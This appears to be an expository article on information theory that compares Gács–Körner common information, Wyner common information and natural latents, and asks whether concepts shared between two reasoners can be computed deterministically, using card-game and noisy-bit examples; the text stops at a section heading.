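# Can shared concepts between two AI systems always be computed deterministically?

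## What it means for two observers to share a concept

In information theory, common information is the information that two separate bodies of data share. In the strictest sense, two observers share a variable when each can compute it alone. For example, two people who buy the same newspaper in different cities can both read the date. In a looser sense, they share a variable when it explains the dependence between their data, even if neither can work out its value. In the 1970s, Gács and Körner formalized the first sense and Wyner formalized the second. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) describes Gács and Körner as looking for the largest function that both sides can compute, and Wyner as looking for the smallest factor that explains the dependence. The two quantities are equal only when the common function explains all of the dependence.

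The distinction now matters in the theory of artificial intelligence, where researchers want to know whether a machine's concepts correspond to those of humans or of another machine. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two reasoners who predict the same observations equally well. Each explains the observations with latent variables, which are quantities a model adds to account for what it observes, such as the bias of a die or the temperature of a gas. The two sets of latent variables need not match. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this difficulty famous by arguing that two theories can agree on every testable prediction and still have entirely different internal structures.

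In the simplest case, one observer has data X and another has data Y. Both are random variables, and their joint distribution gives the probability of every pair of values. Is there a variable that captures the relationship between X and Y and that each observer can compute from its own data alone?

### Measuring information in bits

The entropy H(X) of a random variable measures how uncertain its value is, in bits. If x occurs with probability p(x), then

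H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)).

A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, a fair six-sided die has 2.58 bits, and a coin that lands heads nine times out of ten has only 0.47. *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory* (Witten, 2018) derives the entropy formula by counting. If the biased coin is tossed N times, where N is large, the sequence will almost certainly have close to 0.9N heads. There are about 2^(0.47N) such sequences, so about 0.47N bits are enough to specify which one occurred.

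Conditional entropy, H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. Suppose a caller reads out a fair bit X over a poor telephone line, and the listener hears Y, which differs from X one time in ten. The listener still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about X.

Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X, on average. For the telephone line, it is 0.53 bits. It is the same in both directions and is zero exactly when X and Y are independent.

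Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z), is the information Y adds about X for someone who already knows Z. It can be larger or smaller than I(X;Y). *Anatomy of a Bit* (2011) uses two coins and their parity to show how it can be larger. If X and Y are separate fair coins and Z records whether they match, I(X;Y) is zero, but anyone who knows Z can infer one coin from the other, so I(X;Y|Z) is 1 bit. For the smaller case, suppose two people receive the same bit from a caller over two equally noisy lines. Their reports have 0.32 bits of mutual information, but zero for someone who knows the original bit, because the errors on the two lines are independent.

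### Plain functions and functions with a private coin

A variable V is a deterministic function of X when the value of X fixes the value of V. Then V = f(X), and the conditional entropy H(V|X) is zero. A randomised function also takes a random input R that is independent of X, so V = f(X,R).

Every noisy relation between two variables can be written in this second form. *Structure and Complexity of Perfect Functional Representations* (Coban, Shkel and Telatar, 2026) starts from this result, which is called the functional representation lemma. One way to see why it holds is to imagine writing a list before looking at X. The list has one answer for each value X might take, drawn with the right probabilities for that value. Then one looks at X and reads off the matching answer. The list contains all the randomness and is independent of X, and together X and the list determine Y. On the telephone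 line, a single biased coin can replace the list, because Y equals X unless the coin comes up "error", in which case Y is flipped.

Private randomness can make two observers disagree even when they have the same X and apply the same rule. If each tosses a separate coin that flips their answer one time in ten, their answers will differ 18 per cent of the time. A coin they could both see would not cause this disagreement, but it would then be part of the data that each of them has.

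Exact functions are rare outside textbooks, so the definition needs some slack. X "approximately determines" V when H(V|X) is small. The July 2024 post *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* adopts this convention, and reads the number as the average count of bits needed to specify V for someone who already has X. A footnote to the post leaves open whether some actual function of X then equals V with high probability. One does. Let the observer always guess the most probable value of V given X. The chance of a wrong guess is at most half of H(V|X), a bound that Santhi and Vardy, in *On an Improvement over Rényi's Equivocation Bound*, credit to Hellman and Raviv. With 0.1 bits of remaining uncertainty, the guess fails at most one time in twenty. (At two bits and above the Hellman–Raviv bound is empty. Santhi and Vardy prove another, 1 − 2^(−H(V|X)), which still has some content there.)

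The reverse inference, from accurate guesses to a low H(V|X), is much weaker. Fano's inequality, the subject of *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019), gives an upper limit on the uncertainty that can remain at a given error rate, and this limit grows with the number of values V can take. If V is a string of 100 bits and 1% of guesses are wrong, up to 1.08 bits can remain, more than the entropy of a fair coin flip. Requiring a low H(V|X) is therefore stricter than requiring accurate guesses, and the difference matters most for highly detailed concepts.

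### Mediators and redundant variables

Suppose a closed tank of gas is at equilibrium, X is the exact state of all the molecules in a region near the left wall, and Y is the same for a region near the right wall. Chaotic motion scrambles the details of X and Y, so those details are almost unrelated. But X and Y are still dependent, because fast molecules on the left make fast molecules on the right more likely, and temperature accounts for this dependence.

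A latent variable W is an exact mediator if X and Y are independent given W. Its error is I(X;Y|W), which is zero for an exact mediator. Temperature is very nearly an exact mediator, because once you know it, observing the left region gives you almost no further information about the right.

A variable W is redundant if X alone and Y alone each give as much information about it as the two together. Two errors measure how far W is from meeting this condition. I(W;Y|X) is the information Y adds about W once X is known, and I(W;X|Y) is the information X adds once Y is known. Temperature also nearly meets this condition, since either region contains so many molecules that the other hardly improves the estimate.

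A variable can easily satisfy one condition and fail the other. An earlier web post, also titled *Natural Latents*, gives examples from the same gas. One is a single bit recording whether the gas is above 50 °C. Either region is enough to determine this bit unless the temperature is extremely close to 50 °C, so the bit is redundant. It is a poor mediator, though, because a person who knows only this bit can still use the left region to improve a forecast about the right. The complete state of the left region is trivially a perfect mediator, but it is very far from redundant. A mediator has to include everything that the two regions share even in part, whereas a redundant variable can include only what they share in full.

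The precision of a variable can matter as much as its topic. Suppose W is the exact average energy of all the molecules in both regions. W is a function of (X,Y) and tracks the temperature closely, but it fails both conditions. Anyone who knows W and the left region's energy can subtract to get the right region's energy exactly, so the two regions are strongly dependent given W. The earlier *Natural Latents* post describes the same problem with a die, where the exact frequencies over all the rolls, together with every roll but one, determine the missing roll. The last digits of the average contain a lot of information about the individual parts, unlike the last digits of the temperature, which is an unknown quantity that one can only estimate.

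Wentworth and Lorell call a redundant variable a "redund", but the word's meaning changes between versions of their paper. In the March 2025 draft, they define it for many observables by requiring that dropping any single observable loses no information about the variable. For two observables, this is the definition above. By the September version, they use the word more narrowly, for a variable that each observable nearly determines by itself.

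### Two kinds of natural latent

A natural latent is a variable that is both a mediator and redundant, and the two readings of redundancy yield two kinds. A stochastic natural latent W has three errors:

I(X;Y|W), I(W;Y|X) and I(W;X|Y).

A deterministic natural latent V must satisfy more. It is a mediator that X alone and Y alone each nearly determine, and its errors are

I(X;Y|V), H(V|X) and H(V|Y).

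In either case the total error is the sum of the three, in bits.

Every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one, with no larger total error. This follows because the information one can learn about a variable never exceeds the uncertainty about it, which *The Information Complexity of Decision Trees* (2026) lists as a basic property of mutual information. So I(V;Y|X) is at most H(V|X), and I(V;X|Y) is at most H(V|Y).

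The converse fails for a given variable. Let W be the temperature of the gas together with the roll of a die in another building. The roll has no connection with the gas, so the three stochastic errors stay as they were. But neither region contains any information about it. H(W|X) and H(W|Y) each go up by 2.58 bits, and the deterministic total error by 5.17. (The *Natural Latents* post adds the rainfall in Honolulu on a chosen day in 2033 to the bias of a coin, to the same effect.)

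A reader's comment under *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, an August 2025 post ("∃" means "there exists"), gives an example of a latent that meets the stochastic conditions but not the deterministic ones. The temperature of a bathroom affects whether the mirror fogs, which is X, and whether the bather has goose pimples, which is Y. Suppose there are 32 equally likely temperatures, with fog at the upper 16 and goose pimples at the lower 16. The temperature mediates between mirror and skin, and both give the same information about it, so all three stochastic errors are zero. But looking at the mirror leaves 16 possible temperatures, which is 4 bits of uncertainty, and so does looking at the skin. The temperature therefore has a total error of 8 bits as a deterministic natural latent.

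Replacing the temperature with a single bit that records whether it falls in the upper or the lower half makes the deterministic errors zero as well, and the bit explains everything about the mirror and the skin that the full temperature explained. This depends on the two thresholds being in the same place, as another comment under the post points out. If goose pimples appear only at the lowest 15 temperatures, the bit that records fogging has a deterministic total error of 0.17 bits. The small mismatch causes only a small error here, but it is far from obvious whether the error always stays small.

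### Three places where randomness enters

People who ask whether a shared concept is "random" may mean any of three things, and only one of them is relevant to whether both observers can compute it.

Noise in the observations is the most familiar source of uncertainty. The caller's line is bad, or the molecules in a region of gas could be in any of an enormous number of arrangements at one temperature, so H(X|V) is large. This noise is a problem only when it obscures the shared variable V. For example, two copies of a newspaper can have different stains and creases, but if V is the date and it is legible on both, H(V|X) and H(V|Y) are zero however much noise surrounds it.

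The shared variable W contains randomness, from one observer's point of view, if knowing all of X is not enough to determine W. H(W|X) measures this randomness, and H(W|Y) measures it for the other observer. Sometimes the two observers could determine W by pooling their data, but not always. For a pair of fair bits that usually agree, *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* shows that the variable Wyner's definition selects is not a function of X and Y together. The question about shared concepts is whether this kind of randomness can always be avoided without giving up too much.

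The third kind belongs to machine learning. Training a neural network starts from a random seed, which governs the initial parameters and the order of the training data (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025). Their paper, *PolyPythias*, compared fifty language models, ten seeds at each of five sizes, and found that training dynamics were highly consistent overall, with some outlying runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how far apart such models' predictions are. During training, the predictions first converged, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again, except in the smaller models, which never reconverged.

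A random seed affects a network only during training. After that the parameters stay fixed, and the network's internal activations are a deterministic function of the input. Two seeds give two different functions. How much the functions differ is an important empirical question, partly because Wentworth and Lorell assume that their two reasoners make the same predictions, and separately trained models may not. But the size of the difference is not evidence about whether what the networks share contains randomness.

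### Why plain functions would make translation easier

Suppose two reasoners, Alice and Bob, model the same gas, and each has a latent variable that explains how the left region relates to the right. Alice wants to know whether her concept is computable from Bob's, but this question is incomplete if both concepts contain randomness.

Suppose Alice's and Bob's variables each consist of the temperature of a gas and the result of a coin toss. Each model specifies how its own variable depends on the gas, but neither specifies how the two coins are related. If they are the same coin, Bob's variable determines Alice's completely, but if they are separate coins, his is missing a full bit of hers. Both cases are consistent with everything Alice and Bob believe about the gas, so one has to specify the joint model under which the translation is supposed to hold.

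The March 2025 draft addresses this problem in a section called "Under Which Model?". Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two latent variables are independent of each other given the observations. Alice can always arrange this by discarding her value and using new random bits to draw another from the same distribution given the data. The assumption is coherent, but Bob's concept then yields only a randomised function, which can reproduce the statistical relation between Alice's concept and the gas but cannot recover the particular value she started with.

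The difficulty disappears when the variables are deterministic functions of the data. The state of the gas then fixes the values of both variables, and therefore how they are related. The extra assumption holds automatically in this case, and it holds approximately if the data approximately determine Alice's variable. In the September version, Wentworth and Lorell therefore replace the assumption with a simpler condition, that Alice's variable have low entropy given Bob's. They add that this makes translation possible in principle, but that people or machines who want to communicate still have to find out which words refer to which variables.

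Admitting only latents that are deterministic functions of the data loses generality. A finite amount of data leaves most latent variables in a Bayesian reasoner's model, such as the exact bias of a die, somewhat uncertain, so the restriction could exclude the ordinary case. The restriction would be harmless if every pair (X,Y) with a good stochastic natural latent also had a deterministic one that was nearly as good. In their August 2025 post, Wentworth and Lorell presented a proof of this and announced that they would largely abandon stochastic latents and rewrite their paper, which they thought would remove its weakest parts. One step of the proof turned out to be invalid, and a new proof took them another year.

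## Two observers who share an exact label

If all three errors of a stochastic natural latent are exactly zero, a deterministic natural latent always exists. The proof is short, and a card game can illustrate it.

A dealer has two packs of cards, one for Alice and one for Bob, and a bag of eight numbered counters. The dealer secretly draws a counter. If the number is 1 to 4, Alice and Bob each get a random red card from their own pack. If it is 5 or 6, they each get a random black card, and if it is 7 or 8, they each get a joker. Alice sees only the suit of her own card, X, and Bob sees only the suit of his, Y. The joker counts as a fifth suit. The probabilities of the possible pairs are:

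| | Bob: heart | Bob: diamond | Bob: spade | Bob: club | Bob: joker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice: heart** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Alice: diamond** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Alice: spade** | 0 | 0 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 0 |
| **Alice: club** | 0 | 0 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 0 |
| **Alice: joker** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The positive entries form three blocks, and inside each block X and Y are independent. If Alice has a heart or a diamond, she knows that Bob has a red card, but his card is as likely to be a heart as a diamond.

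### The largest variable both can compute

We can represent Alice's possible suits as five points on the left and Bob's as five points on the right, with a line joining a left point to a right point whenever that pair has positive probability. This graph is bipartite, meaning every line runs from one side to the other. Four of its nine lines join red suits, four join black suits, and one joins the jokers. No line leads from a red suit to a black one or to a joker, so the graph has three separate pieces, called connected components. We write J for the label (red, black or joker) of the component that contains both cards.

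Alice and Bob can each read J off their own card, but they cannot both compute anything more detailed. Suppose Alice computes a variable V as f(X), Bob computes it as g(Y), and their answers always match. Alice can have a heart while Bob has a diamond, so f(heart) must equal g(diamond). The same holds for every line in the graph. Points connected by a chain of lines therefore share one value of V, so V is constant on each component, and anyone who knows J also knows V. For example, V might record only whether the cards are jokers, but it cannot separate hearts from diamonds.

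*On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (2025) traces this graph to Gács and Körner. *A Classical Analog to Entanglement Reversibility* (2015) proves that the largest common function is unique, except for how its values are named.

The blocks may be hard to see in a larger table whose rows and columns are in no particular order. *An Information Theoretic Condition for Perfect Reconstruction* (2024) gives an algorithm for finding them. The algorithm starts from one row and marks every column where that row has a positive entry, then every row with a positive entry in one of those columns, and so on until there is nothing new to mark. The marked rows and columns form one component, and the search starts again from any unmarked row. The running time grows with the square of the total number of rows and columns. The method requires X and Y to have finitely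 many values.

The Gács–Körner common information, K, is the entropy of the component label. In the card game, J is red half the time, and black or joker a quarter of the time each, so

K = H(J) = ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits.

Each player's suit has 2.25 bits of entropy. The other 0.75 bits come from whether the card is a heart or a diamond, or a spade or a club, which each player knows only about their own card.

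### Why the extra randomness can be dropped

The dealer picks the two suits independently given W, the number on the dealer's counter, so W is an exact mediator between the cards. W is also exactly redundant. If Alice holds a heart, the numbers 1 to 4 are equally likely, and seeing Bob's card would not change that. All three stochastic errors are therefore zero.

But neither player can work out the number. A red card leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about it, and any other card leaves 1 bit, so H(W|X) and H(W|Y) are both 1.5 bits. As a deterministic natural latent, W has a total error of 3 bits, compared with zero for J.

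The component label can replace the random variable in this way whenever an exact stochastic natural latent exists. The first half of the proof uses only redundancy. Ahlswede and Körner gave essentially the same argument in *On Common Information and Related Characteristics of Correlated Information Sources* (2006), a manuscript that dates from 1974. Let W be any exactly redundant variable, and write P(w|x) for the probability that W = w given X = x.

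1. Since I(W;Y|X) = 0, Y adds nothing about W once X is known. So P(w|x,y) = P(w|x) for every pair (x,y) that can occur.
2. Since I(W;X|Y) = 0, it is also true that P(w|x,y) = P(w|y). So P(w|x) = P(w|y) whenever a line joins x and y.
3. Following the lines, one finds the same distribution of W at every point of a component. So P(w|x,y) depends only on the component, and W is independent of (X,Y) given J.

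An exactly redundant variable therefore carries no information about the data beyond what J carries, and it may carry less. Suppose an assistant watches the dealer and writes down "red", "black" or "joker", but one time in ten writes one of the wrong words at random. The note is exactly redundant, because a player who knows the true label learns nothing more about the note from the other player's card. But it is not a mediator, because the two cards still match when the note is wrong.

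The second half of the proof adds the assumption that W is an exact mediator.

4. Both X and Y determine J. If some uncertainty about J remained given W, X and Y would both reveal the answer, and so they would be dependent given W. In symbols, H(J|W) ≤ I(X;Y|W) = 0. So W determines J.
5. Take any value w, and let j be the label it determines. By step 3, the pair (X,Y) has the same distribution given w as it has given j. X and Y are independent given w, so they are independent given j.

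J is therefore an exact mediator that each observer can compute, which makes it an exact deterministic natural latent. W consists of J plus some randomness that is independent of the data given J. This randomness can depend on J. For example, the counter has four possible numbers when the cards are red and only two when they are black, but discarding the number and keeping the label loses no information about the cards.

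The theorem requires an exact natural latent, and one of either kind exists only if X and Y are independent inside every component. Every block of the table must then be a rectangle without zeros, in which each row is a multiple of every other row. Real data will almost never meet this condition exactly, and the steps above can fail when there are small errors, because a small discrepancy on each line can add up to a large one over a long path.

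Ahlswede and Körner reached their half of the argument through a communication problem. A sender who sees both X and Y sends one shared message to two receivers, plus a private message to each. One receiver has to reconstruct long runs of X and the other long runs of Y, and neither may get more bits in total than its own data require. This limit is equivalent to the two redundancy conditions, and the longest shared message it allows is K bits per round. So even a sender who sees both cards can put nothing more in the shared message than the label each player already knows.

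### The dependence that no common function explains

For any common function V, the dependence that remains once V is known is

I(X;Y|V) = I(X;Y) − H(V).

Since X determines V, adding V to X gives no further information about Y, so I(X;Y) = I(X,V;Y). This splits into the information V gives about Y and the information X adds once V is known: I(X;Y) = I(V;Y) + I(X;Y|V). Y also determines V, so I(V;Y) = H(V), and rearranging gives the formula above.

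The best common function is J, because it has the most entropy. It leaves I(X;Y) − K bits of the mutual information unexplained. This difference cannot be negative, so K is never more than the mutual information. *An Information Theoretic Condition for Perfect Reconstruction* notes that the inequality is implicit in Gács and Körner's work, and that Wyner later stated it explicitly and credited a private communication from Kaplan.

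In the card game, I(X;Y) is 2.25 + 2.25 − 3 = 1.5 bits, the same as K, so J accounts for all of the mutual information. Now suppose the dealer changes the rule for red cards so that the suits match three times out of four. The four entries in the red block become 3/16, 1/16, 1/16 and 3/16. The graph has the same lines as before, so K is still 1.5 bits, but the mutual information rises to 1.594 bits. Alice's heart is now evidence that Bob has a heart too, and no variable that both can compute accounts for the extra 0.094 bits. By the theorem, no exact stochastic natural latent exists for this table either.

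Alice and Bob cannot exceed 1.5 bits per round by playing thousands of rounds, even if each compresses a long record of suits into a message and the two messages only have to agree with high probability. Gács and Körner proved this in their 1973 paper, *Common Information Is Far Less Than Mutual Information*. As Ahlswede and Körner summarize the result, such codes can exploit only the deterministic part of the dependence, so the weak correlation within the red block adds nothing that both can extract.

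The graph depends only on which entries of the table are zero. The sizes of the other entries affect K only through the total probability of each block, so even rare misdeals that connected all three blocks would cut K from 1.5 bits to zero. According to Ahlswede and Körner, Wyner took this insensitivity as a reason to think that Gács and Körner had the wrong notion of common information. Ahlswede and Körner objected to Wyner's alternative because it can exceed the mutual information, which they thought nothing called "common information" should do. They also thought it was meaningless to ask for the one right notion, since the answer depends on who encodes what and for whom.

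### Shannon's lattice

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described the same object twenty years before Gács and Körner, in a short 1953 note that few people read. Entropy measures the amount of information, but two unrelated coins have the same entropy, so Shannon wanted a definition of the information itself. *A Group Theoretic Model for Information* (Li and Chong, 2007) explains the idea with the example of a message translated faithfully from English into German, which keeps the same information in different words. Shannon treated two variables as the same information if each is a function of the other.

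One can then rank X above V whenever V is a function of X. Any X and Y have a lowest variable above both, which is the pair (X,Y), and a highest variable below both, so this ordering is what mathematicians call a lattice. Shannon called the highest variable below both "common information", and in the card game it is J. *An Information Theoretic Condition for Perfect Reconstruction* notes that Shannon did not say how to construct it, and uses Gács and Körner's construction.

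Mutual information does not correspond to an element of the lattice, so Li and Chong call the term something of a misnomer. In the changed card game, I(X;Y) is 1.594 bits, but Alice and Bob share no variable with 1.594 bits of entropy.

The lattice also has a property that makes shared variables hard to find piece by piece. Suppose one observer sees two fair coins and another sees only whether they match. The second observer's bit shares nothing with either coin alone, but the two coins together determine it. A search that compared the second observer's data with one coin at a time would therefore find no shared variable.

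### Common knowledge

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) arrived at the components by studying what people know about each other's knowledge. An event is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end.

Suppose the dealer gives Alice and Bob a heart each. Both know that at least one of them has a heart. Alice does not know that Bob knows this, because for all she knows he has a diamond, and then he could not tell whether she has a heart. But it is common knowledge that both cards are red. Alice thinks Bob has a heart or a diamond. With either card, he would think she has a heart or a diamond, and with either of those, she would conclude that his card is red. However many times this reasoning is repeated, it leads only to deals in which both cards are red.

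In Aumann's terms, one state is reachable from another if such a chain connects them, and an event is common knowledge exactly when it holds in every state reachable from the true one. Each link in the chain keeps one player's card fixed and varies the other's, which means moving along a line of the graph. The reachable states are therefore the block that contains the true state. J and everything that follows from it are always common knowledge, but nothing else about the cards is. Banerjee and Griffith (2015), in *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information*, count at least four independent discoveries of this structure, including those by Shannon, by Gács and Körner, by Aumann, and by Hexner and Ho.

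Aumann used it to prove that two people who start with the same probabilities cannot "agree to disagree". If their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. Suppose both cards are red and it is common knowledge that Alice gives the event probability q. Then she must give it probability q whether she has a heart or a diamond, so the probability of the event given "red", averaged over her two suits, is also q. If it is also common knowledge that Bob's probability is r, averaging over his suits gives r. Both are the probability of the same event given the same label, so q = r.

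Two people can know each other's probability for an event and still disagree. In Aumann's counterexample, there are four equally likely states, a, b, c and d. One person can tell only whether the state is in {a,b} or {c,d}, and the other only whether it is in {a,b,c} or is d. If the state is a, the first person gives the event {a,d} probability 1/2, the second gives it 1/3, and each knows the other's number. But the second person's number is not common knowledge, because the second person cannot rule out c, and in c the first person would not know whether that number was 1/3 or 1.

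Talking can enlarge the common part. In another of Aumann's examples, two people think every bias of a coin is equally likely, and each privately tosses it once. One gets heads and assigns the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, while the other gets tails and assigns it 1/3. Before they talk, K is zero because all four combinations of results are possible. Once they tell each other their probabilities, each can infer the other's toss, and both move to 1/2. Both people now know both tosses, so K is 1.92 bits.

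If W is exactly redundant, Alice and Bob always give the same probabilities for it (step 2 of the proof), and these probabilities are constant across a component (step 3), so their agreement is common knowledge. But their agreement can be common knowledge without W being redundant. In the original card game, let W record whether the two suits match. If the cards are red or black, Alice and Bob both give a match probability 1/2, and this is common knowledge. Yet they would know whether the suits match if they showed each other their cards.

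## One bit seen through noise

In the card game, a label that both players could read explained all of the dependence between their cards, but the poor telephone line has no such label. Alice reads out a fair bit X, and Bob hears Y, which differs from X with probability p. Information theorists call this pair the doubly symmetric binary source. With p = 0.1, each of the two matching outcomes (both 0 or both 1) has probability 0.45, and each of the two mismatches has probability 0.05.

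All four pairs of values can occur, so the graph of possible pairs has one component and K is 0. A coin that lands heads with probability p has entropy h(p), which is 0.469 bits here, so the mutual information is I = 1 − h(p) = 0.531 bits. Because K is less than I, the two variables have no exact natural latent of either kind.

### A hidden bit behind both copies

Now suppose that a third person tosses a fair bit W and reads it to Alice and Bob over separate lines, each of which flips the bit with probability a. Alice's and Bob's bits differ when exactly one of the lines makes an error, which has probability 2a(1 − a). Setting this equal to p and solving gives

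a = ½(1 − √(1 − 2p)) = 0.053.

With this value of a, X and Y have exactly the same joint distribution as before. Alice and Bob therefore cannot tell whether Bob was listening to Alice or both were listening to someone else, however many rounds they compare.

The errors on the two lines are independent, so W is an exact mediator, but neither observer can compute it with certainty. If Alice guesses that W equals X, she is right 94.7 per cent of the time, and she still has h(a) = 0.298 bits of uncertainty about W. Even X and Y together do not always determine W. When they agree, W matches them 99.7 per cent of the time, but when they differ, W is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The average remaining uncertainty given both is 0.127 bits.

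The two lines do not have to be equally noisy. If they have flip probabilities a and b, W is an exact mediator for the same pair whenever a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) = p. The pair has 1 + h(p) bits of entropy, of which h(a) + h(b) remain once W is known, so W carries

I(X,Y;W) = 1 + h(p) − h(a) − h(b)

bits of information about the pair. If a is zero, W is simply X, and it carries 1 bit. Two equally noisy lines bring this down to 0.873 bits.

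### Wyner's common information

In *The Common Information of Two Dependent Random Variables* (1975), Wyner asked how little information an exact mediator can carry. His common information is

C = min I(X,Y;W), over all W that make X and Y independent.

The minimum is taken over every possible W, including variables with many values. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* recounts that, for the noisy bit, Wyner showed no W gives a lower value than the hidden bit with two equally noisy lines. So C = 1 + h(p) − 2h(a) = 0.873 bits.

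One meaning of C comes from producing correlated data. Alice and Bob are in separate rooms, and each must write a long list of bits so that the two lists together look like many rounds of the telephone line. They may toss private coins, but any correlation has to come from a list of random bits that both receive beforehand. One shared bit per round is enough, since each can copy it and flip the copy 5.3 per cent of the time. C is the smallest number of shared bits per round that suffices when the lists are long and a vanishing error in their distribution is allowed. Less than one bit is enough because Alice and Bob do not need all 2^n possible strings of shared bits for n rounds. A random selection of slightly more than 2^(0.873n) strings, known to both, gives almost the same distribution after each adds private errors.

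The other meaning concerns compression. As in Ahlswede and Körner's set-up for K, a sender has one shared message and two private ones. Wyner limited the total length of the three messages to H(X,Y), here 1.469 bits per round, rather than limiting what each receiver gets. C is the length of the shortest shared message that meets this limit. For the noisy bit, the sender puts 0.873 bits per round in the shared message and 0.298 in each private one. Each receiver therefore gets 1.171 bits per round, although the data it reconstructs has only 1 bit of entropy per round.

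If even a vanishing error is unacceptable, Alice and Bob may need more shared randomness. *Exact Common Information* (Kumar, Li and El Gamal, 2014) requires the generated pair to have exactly the right distribution and allows the shared message to vary in length. For a single round, the shortest possible average length is at least G and less than G + 1 bits, where G is the lowest entropy H(W) of any exact mediator W.

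Their formula for pairs of bits gives G = 0.991 bits at p = 0.1, achieved by a lopsided mediator. With probability 4/9, the mediator makes Alice and Bob both write 1. Otherwise, each independently writes 0 with probability 0.9. This gives the right probabilities for all four pairs. For example, both write 0 with probability 5/9 × 0.81 = 0.45. This mediator has slightly less entropy than the hidden fair bit, but it carries more information about the pair, 0.948 bits. The best mediator therefore depends on whether one minimizes its entropy or the information it carries about the pair.

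Over many rounds, meeting the exact requirement always takes at least C per round. Kumar and colleagues asked whether it ever takes more. Yu and Tan (2022) report in *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* that it sometimes does, for example with the noisy bit.

### Why C is larger than the mutual information

If two observers are to share a mediator, we would also like it to be redundant. For an exact mediator, an identity with a short proof shows that Wyner's quantity measures how far it is from being redundant.

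1. Once W is known, X adds nothing about Y. So X and W together carry no more information about Y than W alone: I(Y;X,W) = I(Y;W).
2. The same quantity also splits the other way, into what X tells about Y and what W adds to it: I(Y;X,W) = I(X;Y) + I(W;Y|X).
3. Therefore I(Y;W) = I(X;Y) + I(W;Y|X).
4. The information W carries about the pair is I(X,Y;W) = I(Y;W) + I(W;X|Y). Substituting step 3 gives

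I(X,Y;W) = I(X;Y) + I(W;Y|X) + I(W;X|Y).

Braun, Jain and colleagues prove the same identity in *Information-theoretic approximations of the nonnegative rank* (2013), a study of matrix factorization. The last two terms of the identity are the redundancy errors. An exact mediator has no other stochastic error, so its total error is I(X,Y;W) − I(X;Y). The least total error of any exact mediator is therefore C − I. For the noisy bit this is 0.342 bits, with 0.171 from each side. Each receiver in the compression problem got the same excess of 0.171 bits.

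The identity implies that C is at least I, because redundancy errors cannot be negative. K is at most I. X and Y are each exact mediators, so C is at most the smaller of H(X) and H(Y). For the noisy bit, K ≤ I ≤ C ≤ H(X) becomes 0 ≤ 0.531 ≤ 0.873 ≤ 1.

C equals I exactly when K does. If C equals I, then the best exact mediator has no redundancy error, which makes it an exact natural latent. The component label is then an exact mediator too, so K also equals I. Conversely, if the component label is an exact mediator, it carries only K = I bits, so C cannot be larger than I. Ahlswede and Körner proved this result and found it somewhat surprising, since C and K measure such different things. It means that when the dependence is random in character, every exact mediator has some redundancy error.

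### Comparing random and deterministic candidates

The hidden bit is a poor deterministic latent. Alice and Bob each have 0.298 bits of uncertainty about it, so its total deterministic error is 0.596. Two simple variables do better. A constant has no uncertainty but leaves all the mutual information unexplained, so its error is I = 0.531. A copy of X is an exact mediator that Alice knows perfectly, but Bob has h(p) bits of uncertainty about it, so its error is h(p) = 0.469.

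No other function of X and Y beats both of these. The four pairs can be arranged in a ring, 00, 01, 11, 10 and back to 00, so that each step changes only one person's bit. If a function V changes value across a step, the person whose bit stays fixed cannot tell which value V has, and this adds h(p)/2 to H(V|X) + H(V|Y). A function that is not constant must change at least twice around the ring to return to its starting value, so its total error is at least h(p), which a copy of X achieves. The lowest total error for a deterministic function is therefore min(I, h(p)), or 0.469 bits at p = 0.1.

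When p is below 0.11, copying one of the bits is best. Above that, the two bits are so weakly related that a constant does better, so the best "shared concept" under this measure carries no information. At the crossover, I and h(p) are both half a bit, which is the largest error the best deterministic choice can have.

Wyner's mediator is not the best stochastic latent either, because a natural latent may leave a little dependence between X and Y unexplained. Finding the best one requires knowing the minimum information W can carry about the pair for given values of I(X;W) and I(Y;W). Gray and Wyner conjectured a formula for this minimum for the noisy bit in 1974, and Yu proved it in *Gray–Wyner and Mutual Information Regions for Doubly Symmetric Binary Sources* (2022). At p = 0.1, the formula implies that the smallest total error for a stochastic latent is 0.269 bits.

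The variable W that reaches this minimum is a noisier version of the hidden bit. When X and Y differ, W is equally likely to be 0 or 1, like the hidden bit. When they agree, W matches them 95.7 per cent of the time, compared with 99.7 per cent for the hidden bit. The extra noise reduces how much one observer's bit adds to the other's knowledge of W, which lowers both redundancy errors, but it also leaves X and Y slightly dependent given W. The table compares the candidates at p = 0.1, in bits.

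| Variable W | I(X;Y\|W) | I(W;Y\|X) | I(W;X\|Y) | Stochastic total | Deterministic total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.531 | 0 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Copy of X | 0 | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Lopsided bit | 0 | 0.208 | 0.208 | 0.417 | 0.503 |
| Hidden fair bit | 0 | 0.171 | 0.171 | 0.342 | 0.596 |
| Blurred hidden bit | 0.064 | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.269 | 0.926 |

Randomness helps here. The best stochastic error is well below the best deterministic one, and the variables with the lowest stochastic errors have the highest deterministic errors. One can't simply remove the randomness from a good stochastic latent, as one could with the dealer's counter. But an observer who uses a copy of X instead of the hidden bit gets only 1.75 times the best stochastic error. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem concerns whether some constant bounds this ratio for every pair of observers.

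### A measure that jumps to zero

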